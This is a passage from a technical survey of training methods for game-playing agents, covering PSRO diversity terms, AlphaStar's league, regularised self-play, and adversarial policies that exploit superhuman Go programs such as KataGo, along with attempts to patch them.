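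Yao and colleagues close this gap with a method called policy space diversity. They start with the policy hull, the set of all mixtures that the population can play, and reward a new policy for its distance from the nearest one. In each round, the learner looks for the policy

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \left\{ u(\pi, \sigma) + \lambda \min_{\mu \in H} \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\Vert\,\mu(s)\big)\right] \right\}$$

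The first term is the payoff against the opponent's equilibrium mixture σ, as in ordinary PSRO. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the closest mixture μ in the hull H, averaged over the situations s that come up in play. The weight λ sets how much this divergence counts. Finding the closest mixture exactly would take a lot of computation, so the program samples several mixtures and uses the smallest divergence.

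This measure has the advantage of being linked to exploitability. Yao and colleagues define population exploitability as the lowest exploitability of any mixture the population can play. It never rises as the hull grows, but enlarging the gamescape does not guarantee this.

Their theorem that a larger hull reduces population exploitability is slightly too strong. In the example above, adding the useless strategy enlarges the hull but leaves exploitability at 0.40. The method would probably still choose X, because X earns more than the useless strategy and its behaviour is equally new.

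Behaviour-based measures of diversity, unlike payoff-based ones, can detect a difference between agents before any opponent makes it affect the outcome of a game. But they also reward differences that never affect the outcome. For example, a StarCraft agent could count as different because it walks an idle worker in circles. An exploiter gains nothing from doing this because its reward depends on beating the target.

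### Comparisons in games with known exploitability

Yao and colleagues measured the effect of the diversity term in Leduc Hold'em, which is small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly. When the diversity term has a weight of zero, the method is ordinary PSRO. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Weight λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

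The best weight on the diversity term reduced exploitability by about 40%, while the largest made the result worse than using no diversity term. The effect was greater in an artificial game in which a strategy is a point on a plane with seven humps. Ordinary PSRO got stuck around a few humps and ended with an exploitability of 0.409. A weight of 2 lowered this to 0.017, and a weight of 50 lowered it to 0.082.

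In Leduc, calculating the diversity term took only 7.9% of the running time, compared with 59.9% for training the new policies and 31.3% for filling in the payoff table. Choosing the term's weight is harder in a large game. A researcher can try several weights in Leduc and keep the one that gives the lowest exploitability, but this isn't possible in StarCraft.

Yao and colleagues also tested their method on a table of results between 888 policies from AlphaStar's training. It again ended with lower exploitability than ordinary PSRO, rectified Nash, the determinantal method and the 2021 combination. The methods only had to choose among policies that AlphaStar's league had already trained, so this test doesn't show whether training with a diversity term could have produced those policies.

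In Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, policy space diversity again had the lowest exploitability when this was computed exactly for a five-card version. With eight cards, the only comparison possible was to play the final populations against each other. Policy space diversity had a win rate of 57.8% against ordinary PSRO and 64.2% against rectified Nash. Rectified Nash won only 38.7% against ordinary PSRO, so its success in Blotto didn't carry over to Goofspiel.

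The poker and Goofspiel comparisons leave out the two competing payoff-based methods, because the determinantal method could not be combined with reinforcement learning at that scale and the code for the 2021 method was unavailable for complex games. The results in Leduc poker are also poor in absolute terms. Heinrich and Silver's fictitious self-play had reached an exploitability of 0.06 in that game in 2016, although the two papers used different amounts of training.

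Leduc is a limited test. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that it has only 936 decision points that a player can tell apart. An agent returns to the same ones repeatedly and must learn precise probabilities for them to succeed. In a large game, the agent has to play well in a vast number of situations it has never seen.

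None of these experiments compares exploiters with a diversity term at equal computing power, and neither do the StarCraft experiments by Han and colleagues or Huang and colleagues. The existing results are hard to compare because PSRO papers report the exploitability of a mixture of policies, while a league is supposed to produce one robust agent. A fair test would train both methods on a small game for the same number of matches, then calculate the exploitability of the single agent that would be deployed from each.

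### Private objectives in the first AlphaStar league

Designers can also create variety by giving agents different goals from the start. DeepMind did this in the first AlphaStar league, which it described in January 2019. One agent might have to beat a particular competitor, while another might have to beat a range of competitors and also build more of a certain unit. These objectives changed during training, and new agents branched from existing ones. DeepMind had also varied agents' private objectives in its earlier population-based training for the shooting game Quake III.

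An agent trained to beat a single competitor is an early form of exploiter. A bonus for building a certain unit is a hand-designed diversity reward. It works only for differences that the designers think of, but it doesn't require them to measure novelty, and the agent still has to win.

DeepMind chose this league's final agents by sampling from its equilibrium mixture, without using the same agent twice. An opponent in a series of games faced a different agent each time and could not count on a trick that had worked in the previous game. The version published in October 2019 replaced the private objectives with fixed roles and used only the main agents as final agents. The January announcement includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the private objectives.

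### A football league

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used several of these ideas one after another in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*. Their agents controlled ten outfield players in simulated football matches between full teams, and had no human games to imitate.

The agents first trained against the simulator's built-in team. On the largest machine, they won 80% of their games after about five hours by exploiting a weakness in this fixed opponent. All the agents' players ran into the opponent's half, where the built-in team kept getting caught offside, and then charged at goal from the free kick. This tactic left the agents with almost no defence.

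Song and colleagues next used PSRO, with different rewards to encourage different styles. When they kept the built-in team in the population, every agent settled on the charging style, whatever its rewards. In one run, the sixteenth agent had learned some defence but lost to the built-in team, and the seventeenth stopped defending and beat that team again. This single opponent with an obvious weakness had removed most of the variety from the population, so they replaced it with strong agents from other runs.

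Rewarding particular behaviour proved difficult. A bonus for passing led to pointless passes that gave the ball away, and a penalty for losing the ball discouraged passing altogether. Choosing a suitable opponent was easier. Agents that faced a team pressing hard for the ball learned to pass well, even when their only reward came from goals. This supports the case for exploiters, because the right opponent taught a skill that the researchers had struggled to describe in a reward.

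In the last stage, Song and colleagues trained a league with one main agent, which chose its opponents by PFSP, and one exploiter. The exploiter reset in every generation and trained only against the newest main agent. It could start from any of the earlier stages' varied policies and could be rewarded for attacking or defending, so it tested different parts of the main agent's play. Song and colleagues left out league exploiters to save computing power.

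Late in training, each new agent took one to two days to reach an 80% win rate. Exploiters kept beating the newest main agent, which then learned to beat them, so each generation of the main agent still had a serious weakness. We can't tell from this whether the weaknesses were becoming harder to find.

Song and colleagues conclude that the whole procedure improved the agents' general skills, including zone defense and attacking from the wings. But they trained no league without exploiters for comparison, and the final agents had more training than the earlier ones, so the study cannot show how much the exploiters contributed. It is useful mainly as an account of what went wrong with each method.

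### Self-play without a population

DeepNash, the agent DeepMind built for the board game Stratego in 2022, was designed to work without the population of players that all of these methods add to self-play. It learns by self-play with a penalty that keeps its policy close to a reference policy, and as training proceeds, the reference moves to where the policy has settled. The current policy is meant to approach an equilibrium by itself, which would make a league or a mixture of old players unnecessary.

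A simpler method of the same kind, magnetic mirror descent, shows how such a penalty can stop cycling. At each update, the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t) \right\}$$

The first term favours actions with a high estimated value q. The second pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, such as one that chooses every action equally often. The third limits the change from the current policy π<sub>t</sub>, and η sets the step size.

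In rock, paper, scissors, the first term pushes the policy around the equal mixture, from rock towards paper and then scissors. With α = 0 and η = 0.1, a policy close to the equal mixture spirals outwards, getting about 0.2% further away with each update. With α = 0.1, the pull towards the reference is stronger than this drift, so the distance shrinks by about 0.8% per update and the policy spirals in to the equilibrium. In games where the equilibrium is not uniform, a fixed uniform reference leaves the policy slightly away from the equilibrium, so the pull has to be weak or the reference has to move.

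Rudolph and colleagues noticed that standard policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly to increase reward, already have similar parts. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used, limits the size of each update and can include an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. With a uniform reference, the pull in the formula above is equivalent to such a bonus. The team therefore suspected that policy gradient methods had done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had set the bonus too low.

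To test this, they wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in five games with between 6 million and 27 million decision situations. One was a version of Liar's Dice. The other four were versions of noughts and crosses and small-board Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They compared seven algorithms, trying 50 settings of each in every game with three runs per setting. They then reran each algorithm's five best settings in each game with ten new random starts, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

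| Method | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, phasic policy gradient, magnetic mirror descent | Policy gradient self-play | Lowest exploitability overall, roughly equal to one another |
| R-NaD, the algorithm behind DeepNash | Regularised self-play | Matched them in a few cases, usually worse |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Responds to its own average play | Matched them in a few cases, usually worse |
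| PSRO | Adds responses to an equilibrium mixture | Poor in three games, occasional success in one version of Hex |
| ESCHER | Minimises regret at each decision | Uncompetitive in every game |

The entropy bonus mattered a great deal. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries ranged from 0 to 0.01. When researchers found that PPO from one of these libraries failed in a game with hidden information, the low default may have been the cause.

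Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses, so the quality of the reinforcement learning could not affect the results. After 512 rounds, the exploitability of its average strategy was still between 0.10 and 0.29 in three of the four board games. A method that adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done had reached about 0.001 or less. Slow convergence is therefore a problem with fictitious play itself, although this result may not apply to PSRO or leagues.

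The main result may not apply to population methods in general. Rudolph and colleagues stress that they have not established that policy gradient methods are better in general. Four of their five games are much alike, and they tested only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of successors. All the algorithms were still improving when training ended at 10 million steps. That limit particularly disadvantages PSRO, which has to divide its steps among many new policies.

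Some of PSRO's disadvantage in the comparison may also come from its learner rather than its population. PSRO trained its new policies with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, while the successful self-play methods used policy gradients. Yao and colleagues trained PSRO's new policies with PPO, a policy-gradient method, in their Leduc experiments, but Rudolph and colleagues didn't include that combination.

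For exploiters, the larger gap is that none of the seven methods was a league like AlphaStar's. The five games are also short, so an agent that randomises enough will try most of the important moves. In StarCraft, a small bonus for randomness is unlikely to lead an agent to build an air force. Regularisation can stop an agent from circling among strategies it already plays, but it doesn't add strategies that self-play never discovers. DeepNash suggests that training for a large game doesn't always require a league, but nobody can calculate DeepNash's exploitability in full Stratego.

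AlphaStar used both remedies. Its penalty for moving away from the imitation network resembles the pull towards ρ, with human play as the reference. In the small-scale experiments, that penalty helped more than the exploiters did, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from better exploration and how much from less cycling.

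## Attacks on finished agents by newly trained opponents

To find out how brittle a finished agent is, researchers can freeze it, train a new opponent solely to beat it, and report how often that opponent wins. Unlike a main exploiter in a league, this opponent can train for as long as the researchers' budget allows. Most of the studies described so far instead matched agents from the same experiments against one another, which can miss a flaw that none of those agents exploited.

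In a symmetric game, an equally good opponent wins about half the time, so an attack succeeds only if it wins clearly more than that. As with any search for exploits, the result is a lower bound on the agent's weakness. A high win rate can also mean that the attacker is just a better player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) therefore looks for a cycle in which the attacker beats the target, the target beats some third player, and that player beats the attacker. It also tracks how much computation the attacker's training uses, because training another program for longer could simply produce a stronger player. Testing an agent this way requires players with opposed interests, because in a cooperative game the attacker can simply learn to sabotage the game, as reported in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025).

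### Learning an approximate best response

In 2020, Timbers and colleagues proposed a general version of the test, which they call approximate exploitability. Their attacker is built like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses moves by tree search, exploring many possible continuations with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Its search normally predicts the opponent's moves the same way it chooses its own. The attacker instead predicts them with the frozen target's policy, so its search can find moves that work against this target but would be mistakes against anyone else. In card games, it also uses that policy to calculate which hidden cards the target probably holds, based on its play so far.

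Timbers and colleagues checked the method in Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, two games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Against random players, an attacker that stored a separate value for each situation found 97% of the true exploitability in Liar's Dice and almost 100% in Leduc. An attacker that used a neural network, as a large game requires, found 94% in Liar's Dice and 86% in Leduc, so a learned attacker can underestimate exploitability even in a small game.

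The same experiments show why matches against a strong opponent are a poor substitute. The team used a common reinforcement learning method to train agents for both games, and these agents were slightly more exploitable than random players. Yet a near-equilibrium program won only about 30% as much against the Leduc agent as a best response would have, because equilibrium play isn't designed to exploit mistakes.

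In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked a version of AlphaZero they had trained themselves. The attacker learned to beat the target no matter how much the target searched, although the exploit took longer to find when the target searched more. Wang and colleagues cite later figures from the same project, in which the attacker won 90% of games against the target without search and 65% when the target examined 800 positions per move.

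The attack exploited a difference between how people and most computer programs score Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. They score by surrounding territory, and they capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. People then remove "dead" stones, which could not have escaped capture, but most computer versions leave them on the board and count them. The attacker waited until the board was nearly full, and AlphaZero then passed in a position that it wrongly evaluated as a win. Human players would have scored the same board as a win for AlphaZero, so the result is weak evidence about how well it plays under human scoring.

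Timbers and colleagues think such boards came up only at the start of AlphaZero's self-play training, and that it later forgot that passing on them loses. If so, this is the same kind of forgetting that AlphaStar's designers wanted the league to prevent.

### A league under attack in Street Fighter

Ding's 2026 thesis reports the test most directly relevant to leagues. The experiment comes from earlier work on FightLadder, a set of classic fighting games that Ding and others released in 2024 for comparing training methods. The test uses Street Fighter II, with both players controlling Ryu. Separate agents learn to play on the left and right sides of the screen.

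Each method started from a policy trained with PPO against the game's hardest built-in opponent. In independent PPO, one agent on each side then trained against the other's current version. The two-timescale version did the same, but one side learned much more slowly. The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters per side. Ding then froze each method's highest-rated policy on each side and trained a new PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The last three columns give the exploiter's win rate, so lower is better for the method.

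| Method | Training steps, left / right (millions) | Best Elo rating, left / right | Exploiter against left agent | Exploiter against right agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (PPO against the built-in opponent) | – | – | 99% ± 2 | 99% ± 1 | 99% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% ± 0 | 95% ± 1 | 97.5% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% ± 5 | 94% ± 0 | 94% |
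| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% ± 3 | 91% ± 3 | 93.5% |
| Two-timescale PPO | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% ± 2 | 90% ± 5 | 93% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% ± 2 | 88% ± 5 | 92.5% |

Ding concludes that methods such as the league and PSRO can help make policies more robust, but notes that exploiters still beat all of them. The table shows greater robustness only in comparison with the starting policy. Two agents trained only against each other did as well as the league, with about a fourteenth of the training. The averages in the bottom four rows are within 1.5 percentage points of one another, while results for a single agent varied by up to 5 points between random seeds. So the experiment gives no sign that the league's exploiters added any robustness beyond what an agent gains from playing against another learner.

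The league did produce much stronger agents than independent PPO, with a best rating 600 points higher on the left and 339 points higher on the right. At one stage, its left-hand main agent also beat every opposing agent in the league, past or present, except the current right-hand main agent. There was no sign of the 94% in either the ratings or these results.

This is still weak evidence against leagues in general. Every exploiter won at least 88% of the time, which left little room for differences between policies to show, and a final win rate does not distinguish a policy that took weeks to exploit from one that took an hour. Ding chose policies by rating, not role, so the league's entry may not have been a main agent. PSRO's entry was a single policy, although the method's guarantee covers only the mixture. The whole league also ran on one server with eight graphics processors.

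The reward may also have made every method easier to exploit. By default, agents in this game earn three times as much for damage they inflict as they lose for damage they take, so the training game isn't zero-sum and both sides gain from trading blows. An agent that has learned to seek such exchanges could be easy for a patient opponent to beat, and Ding found that people could beat the agents with simple defensive play.

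Ding used a single exploiter set-up throughout to keep the comparison fair, but this may not be enough. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 attacker configurations against each of six defences and found that settings that worked well against one often failed against others. Those attackers tampered with the agent's observations instead of playing against it, but the same thing could easily happen with opponents. If so, a gap of two or three points between methods may reflect how well the exploiter's settings suited each target.

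### From robots to Go

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained what they called adversarial policies against simulated humanoid robots that had learned zero-sum contests by self-play. An adversarial policy only has to beat one fixed victim and may be useless against anyone else. Wang and colleagues note that in these environments the adversary could often win just by making the victim change its actions slightly. But the robots performed below human level. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this left open whether the robots were vulnerable only because they weren't very good.

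Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far above the best humans. KataGo learned by AlphaZero-style self-play, without exploiters. They assumed an attacker who could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters.

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. During tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from a random network that lost almost every game, so it first faced older, weaker versions of its target, as AlphaStar's main exploiters did. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it advanced to newer versions with more search. The adversary could also learn from defeats, because KataGo's training method teaches a network to predict details such as who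 will own each point at the end of the game.

Training the first successful adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues patched this by hand, forbidding KataGo to pass while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory, and ran the attack again.

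This time the adversary found a flaw in the play itself. It forms a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them with a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late, and it loses the ring and usually the game. KataGo could defend the ring simply by capturing the small group inside before the ring runs out of room. According to Tseng and colleagues, amateurs manage this virtually every time.

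Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 test games against the patched program when it played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched program and 97.3% against the unpatched one, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million visits.

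The same adversary loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the spinning-top account, according to which strong play in real games should be mostly transitive. Both findings can be true, because cycles may be rare among strong all-round players and still easy to create deliberately.

Human experts who studied the adversary's games used its attack to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help. The adversary also beat other programs it had never trained against.

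### Training on attacked positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by adding positions based on the cyclic attack to the program's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from these hand-written positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. By repeatedly playing out the positions against itself, KataGo learned to evaluate them.

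The patched May 2023 network won 94% of 2,000 games against the original adversary without any search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the patched network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network after it had undergone a full year of such training. One adversary, produced by further training the one that had attacked the May network, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It still used a cyclic attack, but it formed almost the same shape inside the ring every time. They suspect that the patch had made other variants ineffective.

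A second adversary started from a very early version of the original, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack, to encourage it to find a different one. It won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits with a new exploit. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, which a human would not do, expecting to capture one back. But Go has a rule against repeating an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the board so that this rule forbids the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The mistake is especially strange because KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

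This weakness probably predates the patch, since Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions. The gift attack also holds up less well than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searches more. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, beat the December network by hand when it was limited to one visit per move, apparently with this attack, but *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the attack demands more precision as search increases and is difficult for people to learn.

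In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training data. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which draws KataGo into a larger, oblong ring. This adversary won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits.

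### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Patching one exploit at a time leaves the others, so Tseng and colleagues next automated the contest. They began with the unpatched 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest in self-play.
2. Freeze the new KataGo, and train the adversary further until it wins often enough or uses up its computing budget.

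Each new KataGo soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat all the earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which kept the games from every earlier round because of an unplanned choice of settings.

The ninth adversary, which no version of KataGo had trained against, won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Two other adversaries attacked the final network without having played any of the intermediate ones. One again started from the early version of the original adversary and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished cyclic adversary and won 91% and 5% at the same visit counts. All three adversaries used cyclic attacks.

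The retrained program also became weaker at ordinary Go. When Tseng and colleagues played the final network against the unpatched original at 4,096 visits each, the original won 66% of games. They had given adversarial games a much larger share of training than Wu did, accepting in advance that the program would lose some strength.

The middle rounds show that an attack can fail even when the agent is still vulnerable. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the adversary did poorly once KataGo used 16 or more visits. If the experiment had stopped after the eighth round, KataGo might have looked nearly safe. But the ninth adversary could beat the networks from every round, including those three, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had apparently kept refining an approach that worked a little and never found the better one.

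### A different network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional neural networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Wu suggested that KataGo might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails when the group forms a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might not learn the same rule.

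Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a Go program from scratch without a convolutional network. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Although the original adversary loses to amateurs and had never trained against this program, it won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games against the program at 65,536 visits, again with a cyclic attack. The weakness therefore can't be due to convolutional networks alone. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

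In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) combined the two kinds of network instead. The combined network played better than a convolutional network of similar size, and it lowered one measure of vulnerability to the cyclic attack from 70% to 24% on 24 recorded games provided by Wang and colleagues. But KataGo's patched networks also did well against old attacks, so we can't tell from this result how the combined network would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

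The table lists results against newly trained adversaries. The last column compares the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train its target.

| Target | Defence | Target's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 network | None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 network | Attacked positions | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
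| December 2023 network | Attacked positions | 512 | 91% (gift) | 6% |
| December 2023 network | Attacked positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 network | Attacked positions, old and new | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 network | Attacked positions, old and new | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Final retrained network | Nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Final retrained network | Nine rounds | 512 | 91% | 9% |
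| Final retrained network | Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Different network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is misleading on its own because the transformer program took little compute to train, and most of the adversary's compute went into the original attack on KataGo. The adversary's further training used about 73% as much compute as training the transformer program.

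### How the nine rounds differ from a league

Like a league, this procedure trains an attacker against a frozen or current main agent, adds that attacker to the main agent's opponents, and repeats. But it leaves out several things AlphaStar's designers relied on.

| | AlphaStar's league | Nine rounds in Go |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers training at once | Nine | One |
| Where an attacker starts | Human imitation network, after each reset | The previous round's attacker |
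| When the main agent trains | Throughout | After each attack has finished |
| Main agent's games against attackers | More when they win more often | 18%, all against the latest one |
| Attackers' share of computing power | 75% | 95% |
| Main agent at the start | Imitation of human players | A finished superhuman program |

The lack of resets between rounds may matter most. Each adversary was trained from the previous one, so it started every round already using the cyclic attack, and all nine rounds produced variations of that attack. These differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, which are minor details to a human. However, resetting the adversary does not guarantee a new kind of attack. Training from the early version of the adversary produced the gift attack against the December 2023 network, but another cyclic attack against the retrained network.

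The main agent's starting point could also matter. KataGo had completed about 21,700 GPU-days of self-play (measured on V100 graphics processors) before the first round of defence, and the nine rounds added only 282. Its way of judging groups was already well established, so the extra training may have added exceptions without changing the underlying rule. A program trained against exploiters from the beginning might have learned a better rule. Nobody has shown this for Go, though Tseng and colleagues list populations of strategies, including PSRO and AlphaStar's league, among the approaches worth trying.

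A league like AlphaStar's might not have found the cyclic attack, because its penalty for moving away from human play discourages such odd strategies.

Searching for exploits takes a lot of computing. Over the nine rounds that Tseng and colleagues ran, the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as the defences. They call this the bottleneck of their method, and they were still finding exploits when their computing budget ran out.

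### How far a patch reaches

In each of these experiments, the patch worked against the exploit in the training data, cutting the December adversary's win rate from 65% to 3% and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0%. Each time, a newly trained adversary then found another exploit, usually one similar to the last. A person who has learned to capture the stones inside the ring can beat all the cyclic variants, but KataGo, even with thousands of examples, seems to have learned each variant more or less separately.

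The patches gave more general protection at high search, but not at low search. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary won 97% of games against the unpatched program, while two adversaries from outside the nine rounds won only 4% and 5% against the retrained network. Raising the target's search from 256 to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the compute needed to train one of these two adversaries, largely because the training games took more compute. But some attacks still survive deep search, since the ninth adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. At 256 visits, one of the outside adversaries was winning more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original had learned to beat the unpatched program.

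Win rates alone don't capture this kind of progress, so Tseng and colleagues also define robustness by the price of an attack. For a chosen win rate w, it is the least computation that could train an adversary ν to beat the policy π at least that often:

$$C_w(\pi) = \min_{\nu}\,\{\text{cost of training } \nu \;:\; \Pr(\nu \text{ beats } \pi) \ge w\}$$

The adversary may not use more computation per move than π does. This definition formalizes an earlier suggestion by Timbers and colleagues to measure how hard an exploit is to find. Estimates of the training needed to reach a given win rate against π can only be too high, since an attack that needs less training may exist, whereas approximate exploitability can only be too low. A 50% win rate never requires more training than π received, because anyone could repeat that training and get an equal opponent.

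By this measure, a network isn't robust if it loses to an adversary trained with 5% or 10% as much compute as the network itself, even if it withstands older attacks. Comparisons between networks are less certain because adversary training is unpredictable. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search. When an adversary stopped improving, the researchers could not tell whether it was permanently stuck or about to improve suddenly.

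Because defending against a known attack takes so little compute, Tseng and colleagues hope that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, if someone found a way to produce them with much less compute. The number needed depends on how well each patch generalises, and so far variants of a single attack have survived nine rounds and more than a year of patching. They also suggest letting the program keep learning after its release, so that it could adapt while an adversary was still practising on it, as a main agent does in a league.

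## Matches against human players

A person may notice within a few games that an agent always chases a retreating unit, and plan the next game around that habit. A trained adversary, by contrast, changes its play in small steps over a very large number of games, and it can build only on moves it has tried. People can also invent a strategy that no agent in the training pool has used, or copy one, as Go experts copied the cyclic attack from the program that found it.

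In 2017, the AI laboratory OpenAI built a bot to play a one-against-one version of Dota 2, a video game in which two teams normally try to destroy each other's base. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, the professional player Sumail called the bot "unbeatable", but another player, Pajkatt, beat a version of it by luring it into fights and healing himself with items such as a magic wand. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent who had the wand so early.

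At The International, the annual Dota championship, OpenAI invited players to beat the bot by any means, and they played more than 1,000 games. Three types of exploit worked. In one, the player kept luring the bot's computer-controlled soldiers just as they appeared, until dozens were chasing the player and the bot was in a situation unlike any it had encountered.

Players usually need repeated games against an opponent they can recognise to find such tricks. Someone who meets an agent once, without knowing what it is, will probably play as they normally do.

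### AlphaStar on the public ladder

AlphaStar's best-known results come from one-off games against strangers. In 2019, DeepMind ran the main agents from its 44-day league on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which chose the maps and opponents. The agents played under anonymous accounts and had no information identifying their opponents. For each race, Vinyals and colleagues first rated the day-27 version over 60 games. The final version started from that rating and played 30 more games.

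| AlphaStar's race | Final rating | Wins in the last 30 games |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 |

These ratings put all three agents in Grandmaster, the game's top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues chose the conditions to estimate the agents' strength against opponents who were not adapting to them. They state that the games do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar under repeated play.

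Suppose an agent wins 83% of its ordinary games but only 10% of its games against a cannon rush, and one opponent in 30 tries the rush. Its overall win rate is about 81%, so the weakness barely affects its rating. But an opponent who knew about the weakness could win 90% of their games by rushing every time.

Huang and colleagues went through the replays that DeepMind released of AlphaStar's Battle.net games and found that Grandmaster players had beaten it easily with uncommon strategies, including cannon rushes when both sides played Protoss. They think AlphaStar was vulnerable because it rarely scouted effectively and so didn't know what its opponent was doing.

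It is unclear how many games AlphaStar lost to cannon rushes, or which version lost them. The final Protoss agent lost three of its 14 games against Protoss opponents, so it lost to cannon rushes at most three times. A few losses are not enough to estimate how often the rush would work, but they suggest that league training left a weakness, because the opponents had no chance to study the agent first.

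The losses are surprising because DeepMind's held-out test strategies included a cannon rush. But that test had a low pass mark, and a trained agent played the rush. A Grandmaster may play it better or adapt it to the defender's response.

### The earlier show matches

AlphaStar had already played professionals in late 2018, but with agents from DeepMind's first league, the one with private objectives. These agents beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) 5–0. TLO is a top professional with the Zerg race, but he had to play Protoss, the only race the agents had learned. After another week of training, agents from the same league beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) 5–0. DeepMind describes MaNa as one of the ten strongest Protoss players.

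A 5–0 score against a professional shows great strength, but each series was short and the agent changed from game to game, which gave the player little chance to learn. The agents could also see everything visible to their units at once, while a human has to move a camera around the map.

DeepMind then trained a new agent that had to use the camera, and MaNa beat a prototype of it in an exhibition game.

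| Opponent | AlphaStar agent | Training | Result for AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLO | Different agents from the first league | About 9 days | 5–0 |
| MaNa | Different agents from the first league | About 14 days | 5–0 |
| MaNa, exhibition | Prototype using the camera | 7 days against the first league | 0–1 |
| Strangers on Battle.net | One main agent per race from the second league | 44 days | 61 wins in 90 games |

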